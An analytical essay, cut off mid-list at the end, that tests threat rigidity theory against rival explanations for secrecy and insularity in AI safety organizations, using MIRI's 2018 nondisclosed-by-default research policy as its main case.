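# Secrecy, Insularity and Narrow Research Agendas in AI Safety Organizations: Is Threat Rigidity the Cause?

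## What threat rigidity is and how it could be recognized

AI safety organizations try to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. They include independent nonprofits, university centers, and teams inside the companies that build the most capable systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Much of their technical work concerns alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is one of the oldest of these organizations. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and for years it studied the mathematics of how a very capable AI might reason and make decisions. In 2018 MIRI stopped publishing most of its research, and it later turned to public campaigning.

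Threat rigidity is a theory from organizational psychology which holds that people and organizations under threat take in less information, leave decisions to fewer people and repeat what they already know how to do. Some AI safety organizations have behaved similarly by keeping research private, hiring from a small circle and converging on a few research directions. This resemblance makes threat rigidity only a possible explanation. The evidence for the theory comes from stressed individuals, small groups and organizations in crisis, so applying it to AI safety organizations is an inference. Organizations that feel no threat can also be secretive or clannish for other reasons.

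### The model of Staw, Sandelands and Dutton

The organizational researchers Staw, Sandelands and Dutton set out the theory in 1981, in *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*. They based it on a review of earlier research, not a new experiment, and argued that the same pattern appeared in studies of stress in individuals, conformity in groups and crisis in organizations. Amabile and Conti (1999), in *Changes in the Work Environment for Creativity During Downsizing*, give the 1981 paper's definition of a threat: an external event or circumstance in which individuals, groups or organizations perceive impending harm to their vital interests. By this definition, an organization that believes it is in danger is under threat even if it is safe, and a danger it has not noticed does not count. The perceived harm must also be to the organization's own interests.

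The model has two mechanisms. In restriction of information, the threatened party uses fewer sources and channels and considers fewer alternatives. In constriction of control, influence moves to fewer people, usually higher up. Both push the party toward its well-learned, or dominant, response, which is the one it has practiced most. The two mechanisms might reinforce each other. For example, a director who hears from three advisers instead of ten has fewer options to weigh, and the seven who no longer have a say cannot suggest the missing ones, so the options that remain are mostly what the organization was already doing.

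In an individual, threat rigidity works largely through attention. A person under stress focuses on the most prominent cues, misses peripheral ones and relies on prior expectations, sometimes overlooking a warning as a result. The closest individual counterpart to control moving up an organization's hierarchy is reliance on habit. Stress makes a person more likely to react in the way they have practiced most, whether or not it suits the task.

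For groups, the prediction depends on what the members believe. If they trace the threat to an outside source and expect to overcome it, the model predicts more cohesion, more support for the existing leaders and more pressure to agree, according to *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a summary of the paper on the practitioner site Psych Safety. Members ignore divergent solutions and play down dissent. This looks much like groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's name for the bad decisions of close-knit groups that prize agreement. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton noticed that every case from which Janis built that theory involved an external threat. They suggested that the threat might start the process, and cited an experiment in which greater cohesion alone did not make decisions worse.

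The prediction reverses when members blame the group's own deficiencies for the threat, or do not expect to win. According to Psych Safety, cohesion then falls, leadership becomes unstable, dissent appears and control loosens. People who invoke the theory tend to forget this part, but it matters for AI safety. A group should become more cohesive if it sees the danger as external and believes it can help avert it, but if it expects to fail, it should if anything become less cohesive. Deep pessimism combined with tight central control is therefore hard for the theory to explain, even if the group looks rigid from outside.

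When an organization is threatened, messages overload its usual channels, so leaders rely on what they already know and simplify their communication. They also centralize authority, formalize procedures and cut costs. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton called this a "mechanistic shift", a phrase that Amabile and Conti adopt in their study.

Rigidity is not necessarily a mistake. When circumstances change a little at a time, the response that worked before will probably work again, and concentrating on it saves time and money. Rigidity does harm when change is radical, because old lessons no longer apply and repeating them makes matters worse. Amabile and Conti and Psych Safety both report this distinction, and the Psych Safety summary adds that the 1981 paper called the effect two-edged, since it raises both an organization's chance of survival and its chance of extinction. A later literature review,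 *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*, similarly concludes that learned responses can be effective but often fail against a threat that is large, new and unforeseen. Advanced AI seems to be such a threat. Even so, showing that an AI safety organization became rigid would not settle whether it chose badly.

### How well the theory has held up

The theory is popular, but its record is mixed. DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than four decades of research in *Old Habits Die Hard*, published in the *Journal of Management*. They concluded that researchers have not been faithful to the theory's assumptions and core arguments and have done little to develop it. They ask for a clearer account of which threats produce rigid responses and under what conditions, and for methods that can follow the effects over time and from one level to another. These gaps make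 the theory harder to apply to AI safety, because the threats there are unusual and the changes took years.

Amabile and Conti's own study illustrates the supporting evidence. They followed an electronics company with more than 30,000 employees through a major downsizing. They happened to have a baseline because they had surveyed 455 employees for an earlier project in January 1993, about four months before the chairman announced cuts of 12 to 15 percent. They surveyed 102 more people in July 1994, during the cuts, 87 in December 1994, as the cuts ended, and 110 in May 1995. Each wave was a fresh random sample. Employees rated their workplace on a scale from 1 to 4.

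The average rating for creativity fell from 2.73 to 2.35 during the cuts, then rose to 2.49 and 2.54, still significantly below where it began. Productivity ratings also fell but had nearly recovered by May 1995. The number of inventions that employees reported to the company dropped by 24 percent, while the workforce shrank by 15 percent. Two other ratings relate closely to the theory's mechanisms. Freedom in one's own work, which centralization ought to reduce, fell from 2.93 to 2.76. Organizational encouragement, which includes an active flow of ideas, fell from 2.58 to 2.24.

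Employees who expected further cuts in their departments gave lower ratings for creativity, as did those whose work groups had broken up, but the cuts a department had already gone through did not predict the ratings. A theory of perceived threat would predict that expected cuts matter more than past ones.

The study has considerable limits. Its three measures of downsizing together accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in the creativity ratings. It covered one company, most of the data are self-reports, and the response rate fell to 29 percent in one wave. Amabile and Conti state that they identified relationships, not causes. They also left the theory's specific predictions, such as the one linking centralization to lost freedom, for later researchers to test. The results fit threat rigidity, but the study was not designed as a test that could refute it.

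*Group Decision Making Under Stress* (Driskell and Salas, 1991) tested one part of threat rigidity theory, the prediction that stress concentrates authority in small groups, and the results counted against it. The subjects were 78 students at a US Navy technical school. Each believed he was working with a partner shown on a screen, but the partner was a recording. The partner was presented as either a lieutenant, who outranked the student, or a seaman, whom the student outranked. The students judged which of two checkerboard patterns had more white in it, over 25 slides with no objectively right answer. Each student made a choice, saw the partner's choice, which usually differed, and then made a final decision. In half of the conditions, the experimenters added stress by warning of tear gas in the room and saying that only the student's own score would count for the team.

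If stress concentrates authority, the senior partner should listen less and the junior partner should defer more. The juniors did defer more, keeping their own answer in 41 percent of disagreements under stress, compared with 57 percent without it. But the seniors also gave way more often, keeping theirs in about 60 percent of disagreements under stress, compared with 73 percent without it. Driskell and Salas concluded that stress made people of both ranks more receptive to what others told them. The earlier experiments they review had mixed results. In one, stressed groups accepted the leader's suggestions more readily; in another, they spent more time asking for opinions. A single session with a stranger on a screen is very different from work at a research institute with a founder and a payroll, and students who yielded on an unanswerable visual puzzle may just have lost confidence. Still,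 the result means we cannot assume that threat automatically constricts control.

Research on work closer to that of AI safety groups gives the theory more support. In *How the Threat of Knowledge Loss Drives Firms' R&D Dynamism*, Asija and Ringov used a quasi-natural experiment (an outside event that happens to affect some firms and not others) and several years of data. They found that the threat of losing knowledge can make a firm's research and development more rigid, though some firms stayed adaptable. This commercial worry differs from a fear of spreading dangerous ideas, but the finding shows that anxiety about what happens to knowledge can narrow research.

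Clark Gilbert's 2005 study of newspapers facing digital media, *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia*, explains how some of the conflicting findings could be compatible. Gilbert separates resource rigidity, a failure to change what an organization invests in, from routine rigidity, a failure to change how it uses those investments. A strong sense of threat helped newspapers overcome resource rigidity but made their routine rigidity worse. Managers who saw the internet as a danger to the business funded online ventures, but they ran those ventures by the habits of print, centralized authority and left little room for experiment.

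An AI safety organization might fund an entirely new program and still be rigid in how it picks ideas, whom it consults and who makes the final decision. A new budget line is therefore weak evidence against threat rigidity. This also makes the theory harder to refute, because both bold and timid spending can be made to fit it, so any test has to rely mostly on evidence about routines.

### Threats to humanity, to funds and to standing

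An AI safety group may feel threatened in at least three ways. It may fear that AI will kill or disempower everyone, fear for its own income, or fear for its standing, for instance that other researchers will dismiss it as unserious. These fears need not rise and fall together. News that makes the danger to humanity look worse can bring the group more donations and respect while making its staff more afraid.

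Staw, Sandelands and Dutton meant threats to the vital interests of the person, group or organization that responds. The student notes *Threat rigidity hypothesis* (2008) list scarce resources, competition and a shrinking market as the typical sources of threat to organizations. Threats to an organization's funds and standing fit this definition. A danger to all of humanity fits only if the definition is extended, on the grounds that the staff are among the potential victims and that the organization exists to prevent the disaster. The extension is reasonable, but the studies described above did not test it, since they concern layoffs, a tear-gas drill and the decline of print.

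Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, makes the opposite prediction from threat rigidity about a loss of funds. It predicts that people facing a loss take more risks in the hope of escaping it, so a threatened organization should try something new. George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues try to reconcile the two theories in *Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change* (2006) by distinguishing a loss of resources from a loss of control. In earlier surveys, managers' ratings of the two correlated at only about 0.50 to 0.56, so managers often see one without the other. They argue that prospect theory applies to the loss of tangible things such as money, while threat rigidity applies to situations that people feel unable to control and whose possible outcomes have no known probabilities.

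George and colleagues illustrate the contrast with two examples. When Wisconsin reduced its contribution to the state university system, the universities departed from established budgeting practice to win the money back. When activist organizations risked losing control to their many constituents, they adopted the structures and procedures that those constituents expected. These cases illustrate a theoretical argument and do not test it. *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* provides some empirical support. It separated the two kinds of threat in the same way and found the effects that the literature predicted for threats, though not for opportunities.

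If this account is right, a funding scare alone is poor evidence for threat rigidity, since it could just as well set off a search for new ideas. Loss of standing could be a resource problem, if a poor reputation loses the group grants, or a control problem, if critics start to dictate what counts as respectable work. When control is threatened, George and colleagues expect the group to copy successful peers. That is a somewhat different kind of rigidity from repeating its own habits, and it could pull a whole field toward the same few projects. Threats to standing may also impair judgment more directly. In an experiment reported in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues found that combining group cohesion with a threat to members' self-esteem produced decisions of the poor quality associated with groupthink.

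The danger to humanity is about as uncontrollable as a threat can be, and people do not agree on its probability, which on George and colleagues' account makes it a strong candidate for producing rigidity. But it does not directly threaten the organization's own survival in the ordinary sense, and it lasts for years instead of arriving as a crisis. The little evidence at hand suggests caution in assuming that people react to such a danger as they do to a threat to their livelihood. *Threat Isn't One Thing*, a psychology column, describes a preregistered study of 2,708 people who wrote a few sentences about a bad future. Threat did not change their scores on reasoning tests, but it did change their writing. Climate change, the topic closest to a danger to all of humanity, made it more analytical, while disease and money worries made it more emotional. A short writing exercise cannot settle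 how an institute behaves over a decade, but the study gives no reason to assume that all threats have the same effect.

### Rival explanations

Three other explanations could produce the same patterns.

One possible explanation is that organizations keep work private because they fear spreading infohazards, meaning true information that could cause harm if it spread. In AI safety, these are mostly ideas that could speed up the building of dangerous AI. Another is that organizations depend on a few donors for nearly all their funding, so they hire, publish and choose projects in ways that suit those donors. A third is that the field is young, with few experts, no settled standards and little outside recognition, and so would be small, informal and narrow whatever anyone in it felt.

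Each can be true alongside the others. An organization can fear for humanity, worry about infohazards and depend on one donor in the same week. What evidence can do is shift the relative weight of the explanations, and only when they disagree about what one should see. The rule for this, a form of Bayes' theorem, multiplies the odds between two explanations by a likelihood ratio: the probability of the observation if one explanation is right, divided by its probability if the other is. With $T$ for threat rigidity, $I$ for infohazards and $E$ for the evidence,

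$$\frac{P(T\mid E)}{P(I\mid E)}=\frac{P(T)}{P(I)}\times\frac{P(E\mid T)}{P(E\mid I)}$$

Suppose, using purely illustrative numbers, that an observer thinks infohazards are twice as likely as threat rigidity to be the main cause of an organization's secrecy, so the odds of threat rigidity to infohazards are 1 to 2. The organization then stops publishing. If each cause would lead to that 80 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.8, or 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 2. Even if the secrecy is striking and matches the theory's description exactly, it doesn't help the observer decide between the two explanations.

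Suppose that the leaders also keep harmless matters, such as next year's budget, from their own staff. If the probability of this is 60 percent under threat rigidity and only 20 percent under infohazards, the ratio is 3, and the odds move to 3 to 2 in favor of threat rigidity. If those are the only two candidates, its probability rises from 33 to 60 percent. Had the leaders shared such matters freely, the ratio would have been 0.4/0.8 and the odds would have fallen to 1 to 4, a probability of 20 percent. These figures are invented, but the difference between the useful clue and the useless one does not depend on them. Multiplying ratios exaggerates the case when the clues are not independent, as when one decision by a founder leads to both secrecy and a hiring freeze.

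### Six tests

Evidence is therefore useful where the explanations make different predictions, which they do on six questions. The predictions for threat rigidity come from the 1981 model and later work on it, and those for the rival explanations follow from what each one claims.

| Test | Threat rigidity | Fear of spreading dangerous information | Dependence on a few funders | Field immaturity |
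|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did perceived threat rise before the change? | Yes, and the change follows it | The perceived danger of publishing rises; other threats need not | Not necessarily; a funder's wishes or share of income change first | Not necessarily; the pattern dates from the early days |
| Did information and control narrow? | Both narrow, and leaders hear less as well as decide more | Outgoing results narrow; incoming advice and unrelated decisions stay open | Control shifts toward the funder, who remains well informed | Both are narrow from the start, for want of people |
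| Was the response familiar or new? | Familiar, at least in its routines | Either, depending on what contains the danger | Whatever the funder favors | Familiar to the founders, who have few models to copy |
| Did its scope fit the stated reason? | Wider than the reason requires | A close fit; harmless work stays public | A better fit with the funder's interests than with the stated reason | A loose fit, from habit and lack of time |
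| Did less threatened organizations do the same? | No, or much less | Yes, if they hold equally dangerous results | Yes, if they share the funder | Yes, if they are equally young |
| Did it reverse when the threat eased? | Yes, perhaps with a delay | Only once the information is harmless or already public | Only once income comes from more sources | It fades as the field grows, whatever the threat |

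Timing distinguishes threat rigidity from funding and immaturity better than from infohazards. This is because of timelines, people's estimates of how long it will take to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks). When timelines shorten, the future looks more frightening and publishing a useful idea looks more dangerous at the same time. A statement of alarm from before a decision is also much stronger evidence than an explanation given years afterward.

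Restriction of information in the 1981 model means that decision makers take in less information, whereas secrecy limits what they let out. MIRI's 2018 policy of keeping results internal by default is therefore not a direct instance of restricted information in the model's sense. It would become one if the policy also cut researchers off from outside criticism, or if staff stopped learning what their colleagues were doing. Similarly, an organization may let only a few people decide what to publish, because a leak cannot be undone, and still argue freely about everything else. Threat rigidity predicts a broader shift in control, in which leaders also decide questions unrelated to secrecy.

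A response can be more or less familiar, and Gilbert's newspapers show that an organization can spend money on something new while still working in familiar ways. The test is most informative when someone states the organization's habits beforehand, because almost any decision will resemble something in its past if one looks for a match afterward.

The wide scope of a secrecy rule is weaker evidence against the infohazard explanation than it may seem. If nobody can tell in advance which result will prove dangerous, it is sensible to withhold everything until someone has checked it. It is stronger evidence if an organization keeps withholding material that its own members consider harmless, although a small staff may leave such work unpublished simply because writing it up takes months.

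In a larger field, comparing organizations would be the strongest test. AI safety has few groups, many of them know one another, and several share donors, so two groups rarely differ only in the threat they face. Comparison is also harder if threatened groups copy successful peers, as George and colleagues propose. A practice may then begin in an unthreatened organization and spread to a threatened one, so finding it in both would not rule out rigidity in the threatened one.

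Whether rigidity appears to reverse after a threat eases depends on what is measured and when. At the company that Amabile and Conti studied, the rating for freedom at work was back to 2.97 five months after the downsizing ended, slightly above its starting point, but the rating for creativity was still lower than before. Control can loosen well before the quality of ideas recovers, so an organization that still produces few new ideas may no longer be rigid. AI safety groups present a more basic obstacle, because a group that believes advanced AI endangers everyone may see no relief from that fear for years. Its finances and reputation can improve within months, however, and a reversal would be easiest to observe after those recoveries.

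## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2018 decision to keep research private

On November 22, 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its research results private. Soares, then its executive director, explained the decision in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (Soares, 2018), a post he wrote with other staff. The post is good evidence of what MIRI's leaders believed at the time, because they did not yet know how the research would turn out. But it was also a recruitment pitch, so they had reason to sound confident, and Soares warned that he was describing his beliefs without trying to prove them.

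### From mathematics to software

MIRI published its first research agenda, Agent Foundations, in 2014. Its researchers wanted mathematics that could describe an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, a problem they call embedded agency. Simple models of decision making treat an agent as separate from its environment, like a chess player looking down at the board. A real AI would be much smaller than its environment, would have to reason about itself, and might have parts that work against each other.

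MIRI's best-known results were very abstract. Logical induction is a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that have not yet been proved or disproved. Functional decision theory is a proposal for how an agent should choose when others can predict or copy its reasoning. In 2016 MIRI added a second agenda that was closer to mainstream machine learning, but it soon found the problems less tractable than its other work. According to MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018), it reduced its focus on that agenda in 2017, and the researchers responsible moved to other projects.

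The research MIRI began in 2017 involved building software. Most modern AI relies on gradient descent, which adjusts a model's internal numbers in many small steps to reduce its errors. Nobody designs the resulting computations, so they are hard to understand. MIRI wanted an entirely different foundation for optimization that would be transparent and possible to align from the start. It also hoped to learn which parts of thinking could be made transparent, and to run experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet tried on a computer. Its programmers wrote much of the code in Haskell, a language with close ties to mathematical logic. Soares gave no technical details and did not expect to give any soon.

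Soares described the purpose of both the old and the new work as "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He gave the example of a ten-year-old who wonders how 8 plus infinity can still be infinity, and what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused about infinity, but later ones developed concepts that any student can now learn. He thought that people were similarly confused about what it means to aim a powerful optimizer at a goal, and that someone had to clear this up before anyone built AGI.

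Deconfusion is hard to measure. Soares wrote that MIRI's results would not make software better at recognizing cats, and that for now people would have to judge them mostly by abstract arguments rather than demonstrations. Outsiders would therefore have struggled to evaluate this research even if MIRI had published all of it.

### The rule and the reasons for it

MIRI called its new policy "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay internal unless MIRI explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. The policy covered most of MIRI's work, including much of the older mathematics, although researchers continued to publish some of that. MIRI had already been withholding more and more of its results since early 2017, and the policy made this practice official.

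One of the five main reasons Soares gave was haste. MIRI considered AGI a likely cause of existential catastrophe, and the speed of recent progress in machine learning alarmed many of its staff. They thought they would reach the critical insights sooner if they did not spend time explaining their work to others.

Soares also saw little value in sharing half-formed ideas. Machine learning researchers were not using logical induction, and people who had read MIRI's papers often misunderstood why it had written them. He compared MIRI's work at the time to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which contained hundreds of pages of observations about electromagnetism. James Clerk Maxwell later condensed these into a few equations, and most scientists could wait for the equations. Soares added that he knew of no venue in AI for a paper that mainly made its authors less confused.

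Privacy might also help researchers focus. Soares believed they spent a surprising amount of effort imagining how their work would look to others, and he noted that many startup founders find it useful to work in secret at first. He did not consider this a major reason on its own.

The fourth reason was the fear of advancing AI capabilities, which Soares explained with two comparisons. Interval arithmetic keeps an upper and a lower bound on every number in a calculation, so that the user knows how large the error could be. It makes computers more trustworthy but no faster, and if MIRI's insights were like that, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory cannot recognize a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to inventing systems that can. An insight of that kind might speed up the building of dangerous AI. Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance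 which kind an insight would be, so he favored delay, possibly for a very long time.

Finally, Soares wrote that this fear was making researchers shy away from new ideas. When MIRI held retreats or set aside rooms where everyone understood that nothing said would be shared outside, researchers reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely. The new rule let them tell colleagues about an idea first and worry about its safety only before sharing it publicly. The evidence for this benefit is the researchers' own impressions, and secrecy may not have been the cause. MIRI (2020) observed that small research retreats often produce unusually good conversations, and presumed that much of the retreats' energy came from being new and short.

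Only some of these reasons concern danger, and they support different explanations.

| Reason | Danger it concerns | Explanation it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Haste | AGI arriving before anyone can align it | Threat rigidity |
| Low value of half-formed ideas | None | Field immaturity |
| Focus | None | None of the four; many organizations want fewer distractions |
| Helping AI capabilities | Useful ideas reaching the wrong people | Infohazards |
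| Freer thinking | The same, through its effect on researchers | Infohazards |

Haste is only weak support for threat rigidity, because any group with a deadline may cut back on writing. The desire for freer thinking counts against threat rigidity, because a rigid organization considers fewer alternatives and MIRI wanted its researchers to consider more. None of this is conclusive, since people under threat can give respectable reasons for decisions made out of fear. Still, if fear of AGI had been the only motive, it would be odd for Soares to have spent so much of his explanation on notebooks and on how few people used logical induction.

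### The costs MIRI expected

Soares listed five ways in which secrecy would make MIRI's work harder:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers and to judge them, since it would have fewer chances to try out collaborations.
- Researchers elsewhere would make slower progress without MIRI's insights.
- MIRI would receive fewer ideas and less feedback from visitors, remote scholars and other outside researchers.
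- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support.
- Keeping secrets would bring social costs and extra administration.

He expected the total cost to be substantial. MIRI would try to offset some of the damage to recruitment, and he was not very worried about slowing down other researchers. He wrote that the remaining costs "will probably be paid in full".

The loss of outside feedback is the effect of secrecy most relevant to threat rigidity, because it would reduce the information coming into MIRI as well as the information going out. But MIRI openly accepted this loss after weighing it against the expected gains. That differs from overlooking the loss under stress, even if MIRI underestimated what the feedback was worth.

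### Where threat rigidity fits and where it does not

The timing gives the theory some support. In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), senior staff reported that since August 2016 they had come to think AGI was more likely to arrive soon. MIRI began withholding more research at about the same time.

Timing alone usually can't show whether threat rigidity or concern about infohazards led to secrecy, but an argument by Soares helps here. He wrote that the risk of helping capabilities matters less if AGI is near, because MIRI's theories would then have little time to influence how people build it. On this view, shorter timelines are a reason to hurry, and they weaken the case for secrecy on grounds of danger. Concern about infohazards could still explain the timing, however, because MIRI had just started looking for a broadly applicable alternative to gradient descent, which could be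 more useful to AI developers than a theorem about decision making.

MIRI was also cautious before 2017. Soares quotes Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, recalling that MIRI "tried paranoidly" to make sure that logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it, and that it had done something similar with an earlier decision theory. A defender of threat rigidity could call this caution a well-learned response that MIRI fell back on when it became more frightened. It is at least as plausible that MIRI had long worried about infohazards and continued to do so.

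MIRI's finances are evidence against threat rigidity. In 2017, MIRI had its best fundraising year to date. Soares said that the drawbacks of secrecy had kept MIRI from making most of its research private years earlier. The policy now seemed workable because funding had become less of a constraint and MIRI no longer saw outreach as its particular strength. An organization that feared for its income would have had good reason to keep its donors informed.

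MIRI was growing, although threat rigidity also predicts that threatened organizations will cut costs and retreat to what they know. At the end of 2017 it set out to hire about ten research staff in two years. By December 2019 it had added eight, with a ninth due in February (MIRI, 2019). It also relaxed its demand that recruits share its sense of which problems and approaches are promising, asking for a "fairly close" match instead of an extremely close one. Applicants did not need a doctorate, a background in machine learning or any research experience. Soares offered to fund, or find funding for, new ideas outside MIRI's agenda if they were good enough.

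The research itself was less of a departure than the hiring suggests. Soares described it as "quite contiguous" with Agent Foundations and warned that anyone who was not excited by logical induction would probably not like the new work either. It grew out of ideas from three insiders, Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Benya Fallenstein, who had begun a predecessor about three years before. MIRI had also already discussed branching out into several simultaneous research programs in 2015 (MIRI, 2017). The newspapers Gilbert studied funded new ventures and then ran them by old habits. MIRI may have done something similar by using new methods and new staff to pursue its leaders' existing view of the problem. That would be a mild form of rigidity, but it could equally come from believing that the view was right.

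### Reactions outside MIRI

Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* called the policy the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about openness in AI. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios the step seemed useful, if only because others would learn from the consequences. OpenAI had already written in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing, although Clark said this was at an early stage. OpenAI's expectation that it would also publish less slightly favors the infohazard explanation, but the two organizations were hardly independent, because their staff knew one another's work and could have shared the same fears.

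Readers also discussed the policy on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, where *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018) had linked to the announcement. Ben Pace found the argument about focus persuasive and called the decision "quite sensible", but he thought secrecy was a very bad strategy for building a research field. David Manheim recognized the problem from biosecurity, where people avoid discussing some defenses in public because doing so might give attackers ideas.

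Another reader, posting as TurnTrout, was planning a dissertation on related problems and worried about duplicating what MIRI already knew, though they understood the decision and thought it might be beneficial. Donald Hobson pointed out that Soares had overlooked future recruits. A student who might join MIRI in five years would prepare by reading its work, and would be less prepared if MIRI withheld it. Hobson suggested that MIRI post even rough notes once it was confident they were safe.

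Donors may be unable to distinguish a group that is protecting dangerous discoveries from one that has discovered nothing, because neither publishes. If they fund both, they reward empty claims, but if they refuse both, they pressure the honest group to reveal things it believes should stay secret. A few trusted people could read the private work and vouch for it, but small donors would then have to trust those people.

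This difficulty may have cost MIRI money. According to MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020), its December 2019 campaign raised about $601,000 toward a goal of $1 million, compared with $947,000 the year before. Several donors had told staff that they disagreed with the policy or could no longer compare MIRI with other charities, and a 2019 review of alignment research had prominently raised the same concerns. But MIRI listed seven other possible causes, including low cryptocurrency prices, changes in tax law and fewer offers to match donations. A handful of large gifts usually decided how well a campaign did, and this time nobody gave more than $100,000. The complaints show that the drawback Soares had predicted was real, but MIRI did not know how much it or any other cause had reduced donations.

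### The verdict of December 2020

MIRI's public descriptions of the new research became less optimistic over time. In its review of 2018, MIRI (2019) called progress "steady and significant" but considerably slower than it would have liked, and blamed the slow pace partly on the usual difficulties of developing software. In December 2019 it still reported steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results.

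A year later, Soares wrote in MIRI's 2020 update that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. They gave up on it partly because the work seemed too slow to finish before someone built AGI. Soares did not know whether the project had failed because MIRI carried out the work badly, because the problem was too hard, or because the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved on to different experiments.

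After the failure, MIRI's leaders remained pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals they had seen, and expected that whatever they tried next would not resemble the research that was popular elsewhere. Whether this was rigid or reasonable depends on why the project failed. If it failed because alignment is very hard, they should if anything have become more pessimistic about other approaches. If MIRI wrote poor software or managed the project badly, the failure is not evidence for or against other approaches. But if the theory behind the project was wrong, and the same theory had led MIRI to dismiss the alternatives, its leaders should have become less sure of those dismissals. Soares thought the theory might have been wrong, so they should have become somewhat less sure unless they had other grounds for the dismissals.

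In other respects MIRI responded flexibly. It gave up its largest project after about four years, while its leaders were as worried about AGI as ever, and it considered hosting a wider range of approaches. Under threat rigidity, we would expect MIRI to hold on to its favored project for longer.

### Could outsiders have found the failure sooner?

In the comments under Bensinger's post, Charlie Steiner wondered what an alternative to neural networks and gradient descent would even look like. He argued that a program that recognizes cats has to be very complicated, and that choosing a different type of model would probably not change that. Another commenter, John Maxwell, thought MIRI was confusing itself by using "optimization" to mean both finding the maximum of a mathematical function and an agent's efforts to change the world. He also argued for several independent safety teams, since they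 were unlikely to all miss the same fatal flaw.

These comments prove little. Steiner was responding to a few sentences about the project's aims, and MIRI had already said that its algorithms would not be sorting cat pictures anytime soon. Nobody knows whether the difficulty he raised was the one that made the project fail. Any ambitious project attracts doubters, and some of them will be right by luck. The comments do show that people outside MIRI were willing to engage with the central idea, even with almost no information about it.

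Secrecy also weakened one of MIRI's checks on its own progress. For several years, MIRI had predicted how much progress it would make in each area of Agent Foundations, then scored the results from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). In 2018 its public work fell short of the predictions in three of five categories. MIRI cautioned that these scores did not reflect its overall progress, because more of the research had stayed private than expected. It made no predictions for 2019 because it could not tell what it would disclose. This left donors and critics with even less information for judging MIRI's work, although the scores had never covered the new software projects.

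On the other hand, MIRI discovered the failure when it was more isolated than before. When the pandemic began, many of its researchers moved to rural areas and lived and worked in small groups. They found that this gave them faster feedback and led to more changes of direction, the largest of which was the decision to move away from the 2017 research. This makes it harder to argue that isolation hid the problem. It also suggests that faster feedback, perhaps from outside reviewers, might have revealed the problem earlier.

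How much outsiders could have helped depends on why the project failed. Reviewers could have found an error in the theory on paper, but only engineers who could read the code would have seen that the software was poor. If the problem was too hard, outsiders might have learned this no faster than MIRI did. Settling the question would require MIRI's internal records, with dates for the disappointing experiments and for the first serious doubts among senior staff. It would also help to show the original plans to experts who don't know how the project ended and ask them what was likely to go wrong. If several of them independently identified the real cause, early review would probably have saved time, but a long list of mostly irrelevant objections would suggest that it might have wasted time.

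Such a review would not have required MIRI to publish. Soares wanted the option to share findings with selected groups, such as other safety teams that kept their work private. A few outside readers, bound to secrecy, could have criticized the research without spreading it. Considerable money was at stake, as MIRI spent about $7.4 million in 2020, although that sum also paid for other research and for moving staff during the pandemic.

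In December 2020 the rule still covered most of MIRI's other research as well. MIRI published some of that research, including a new mathematical framework for describing agents, but cautioned that its public work was unrepresentative of the whole. In a 2024 account of its history, MIRI dates the engineering-heavy program to 2017–2020. It is unclear whether MIRI has since released the program's technical details or withdrawn the rule. A release would be informative, because most of the original reasons for secrecy lapsed when MIRI gave up on the project. MIRI no longer needed to finish it quickly or to protect its researchers from distraction. MIRI could still fear that a release would advance AI capabilities, since a method that fails to make AI safe may still contain ideas that make it more powerful.

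Continued silence would be harder to interpret, because writing up old work takes time. Soares mentioned in 2018 that he had solved the original version of an Agent Foundations agenda problem about how an AI can trust the successors it builds. He promised a paper "soon", then corrected himself to "eventually", because he was not putting much time into writing papers. In its review of that year, MIRI still described the paper as forthcoming. Soares had already decided to publish the result, so fear of it spreading cannot explain the delay.

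## Withholding research because it could be dangerous

Of the five reasons MIRI gave for its secrecy, the fear of helping someone build dangerous AI could best justify the policy by itself. If the argument behind it is sound, an organization with no worries about its own future would also keep results private, and explaining the secrecy would not require threat rigidity.

Much of the vocabulary for this argument comes from *Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The genome of a lethal virus is a data hazard, because an attacker needs the details. An idea hazard is dangerous even without details. For example, a capable physicist who hears that a fission reaction could power a bomb can figure out much of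 the rest. Bostrom also described development hazards, in which progress in a field gives people new powers that lead to bad outcomes, whoever holds them.

His definition is broad enough to cover trade secrets. One of his categories is the "intellectual property hazard", the risk that a firm's competitors will obtain its knowledge. A company could therefore correctly call its recipe for training a model an information hazard, even if a leak would hurt only its shareholders. In AI safety, "infohazard" normally means a danger to the public, and only that kind of danger supports secrecy on safety grounds.

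Bostrom thought that in many cases people should ignore information hazards, because information does so much good. He also warned that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

### The argument for silence

The case for a policy like MIRI's has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some insights that help align AI also help make it more capable.
2. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which insights those are.
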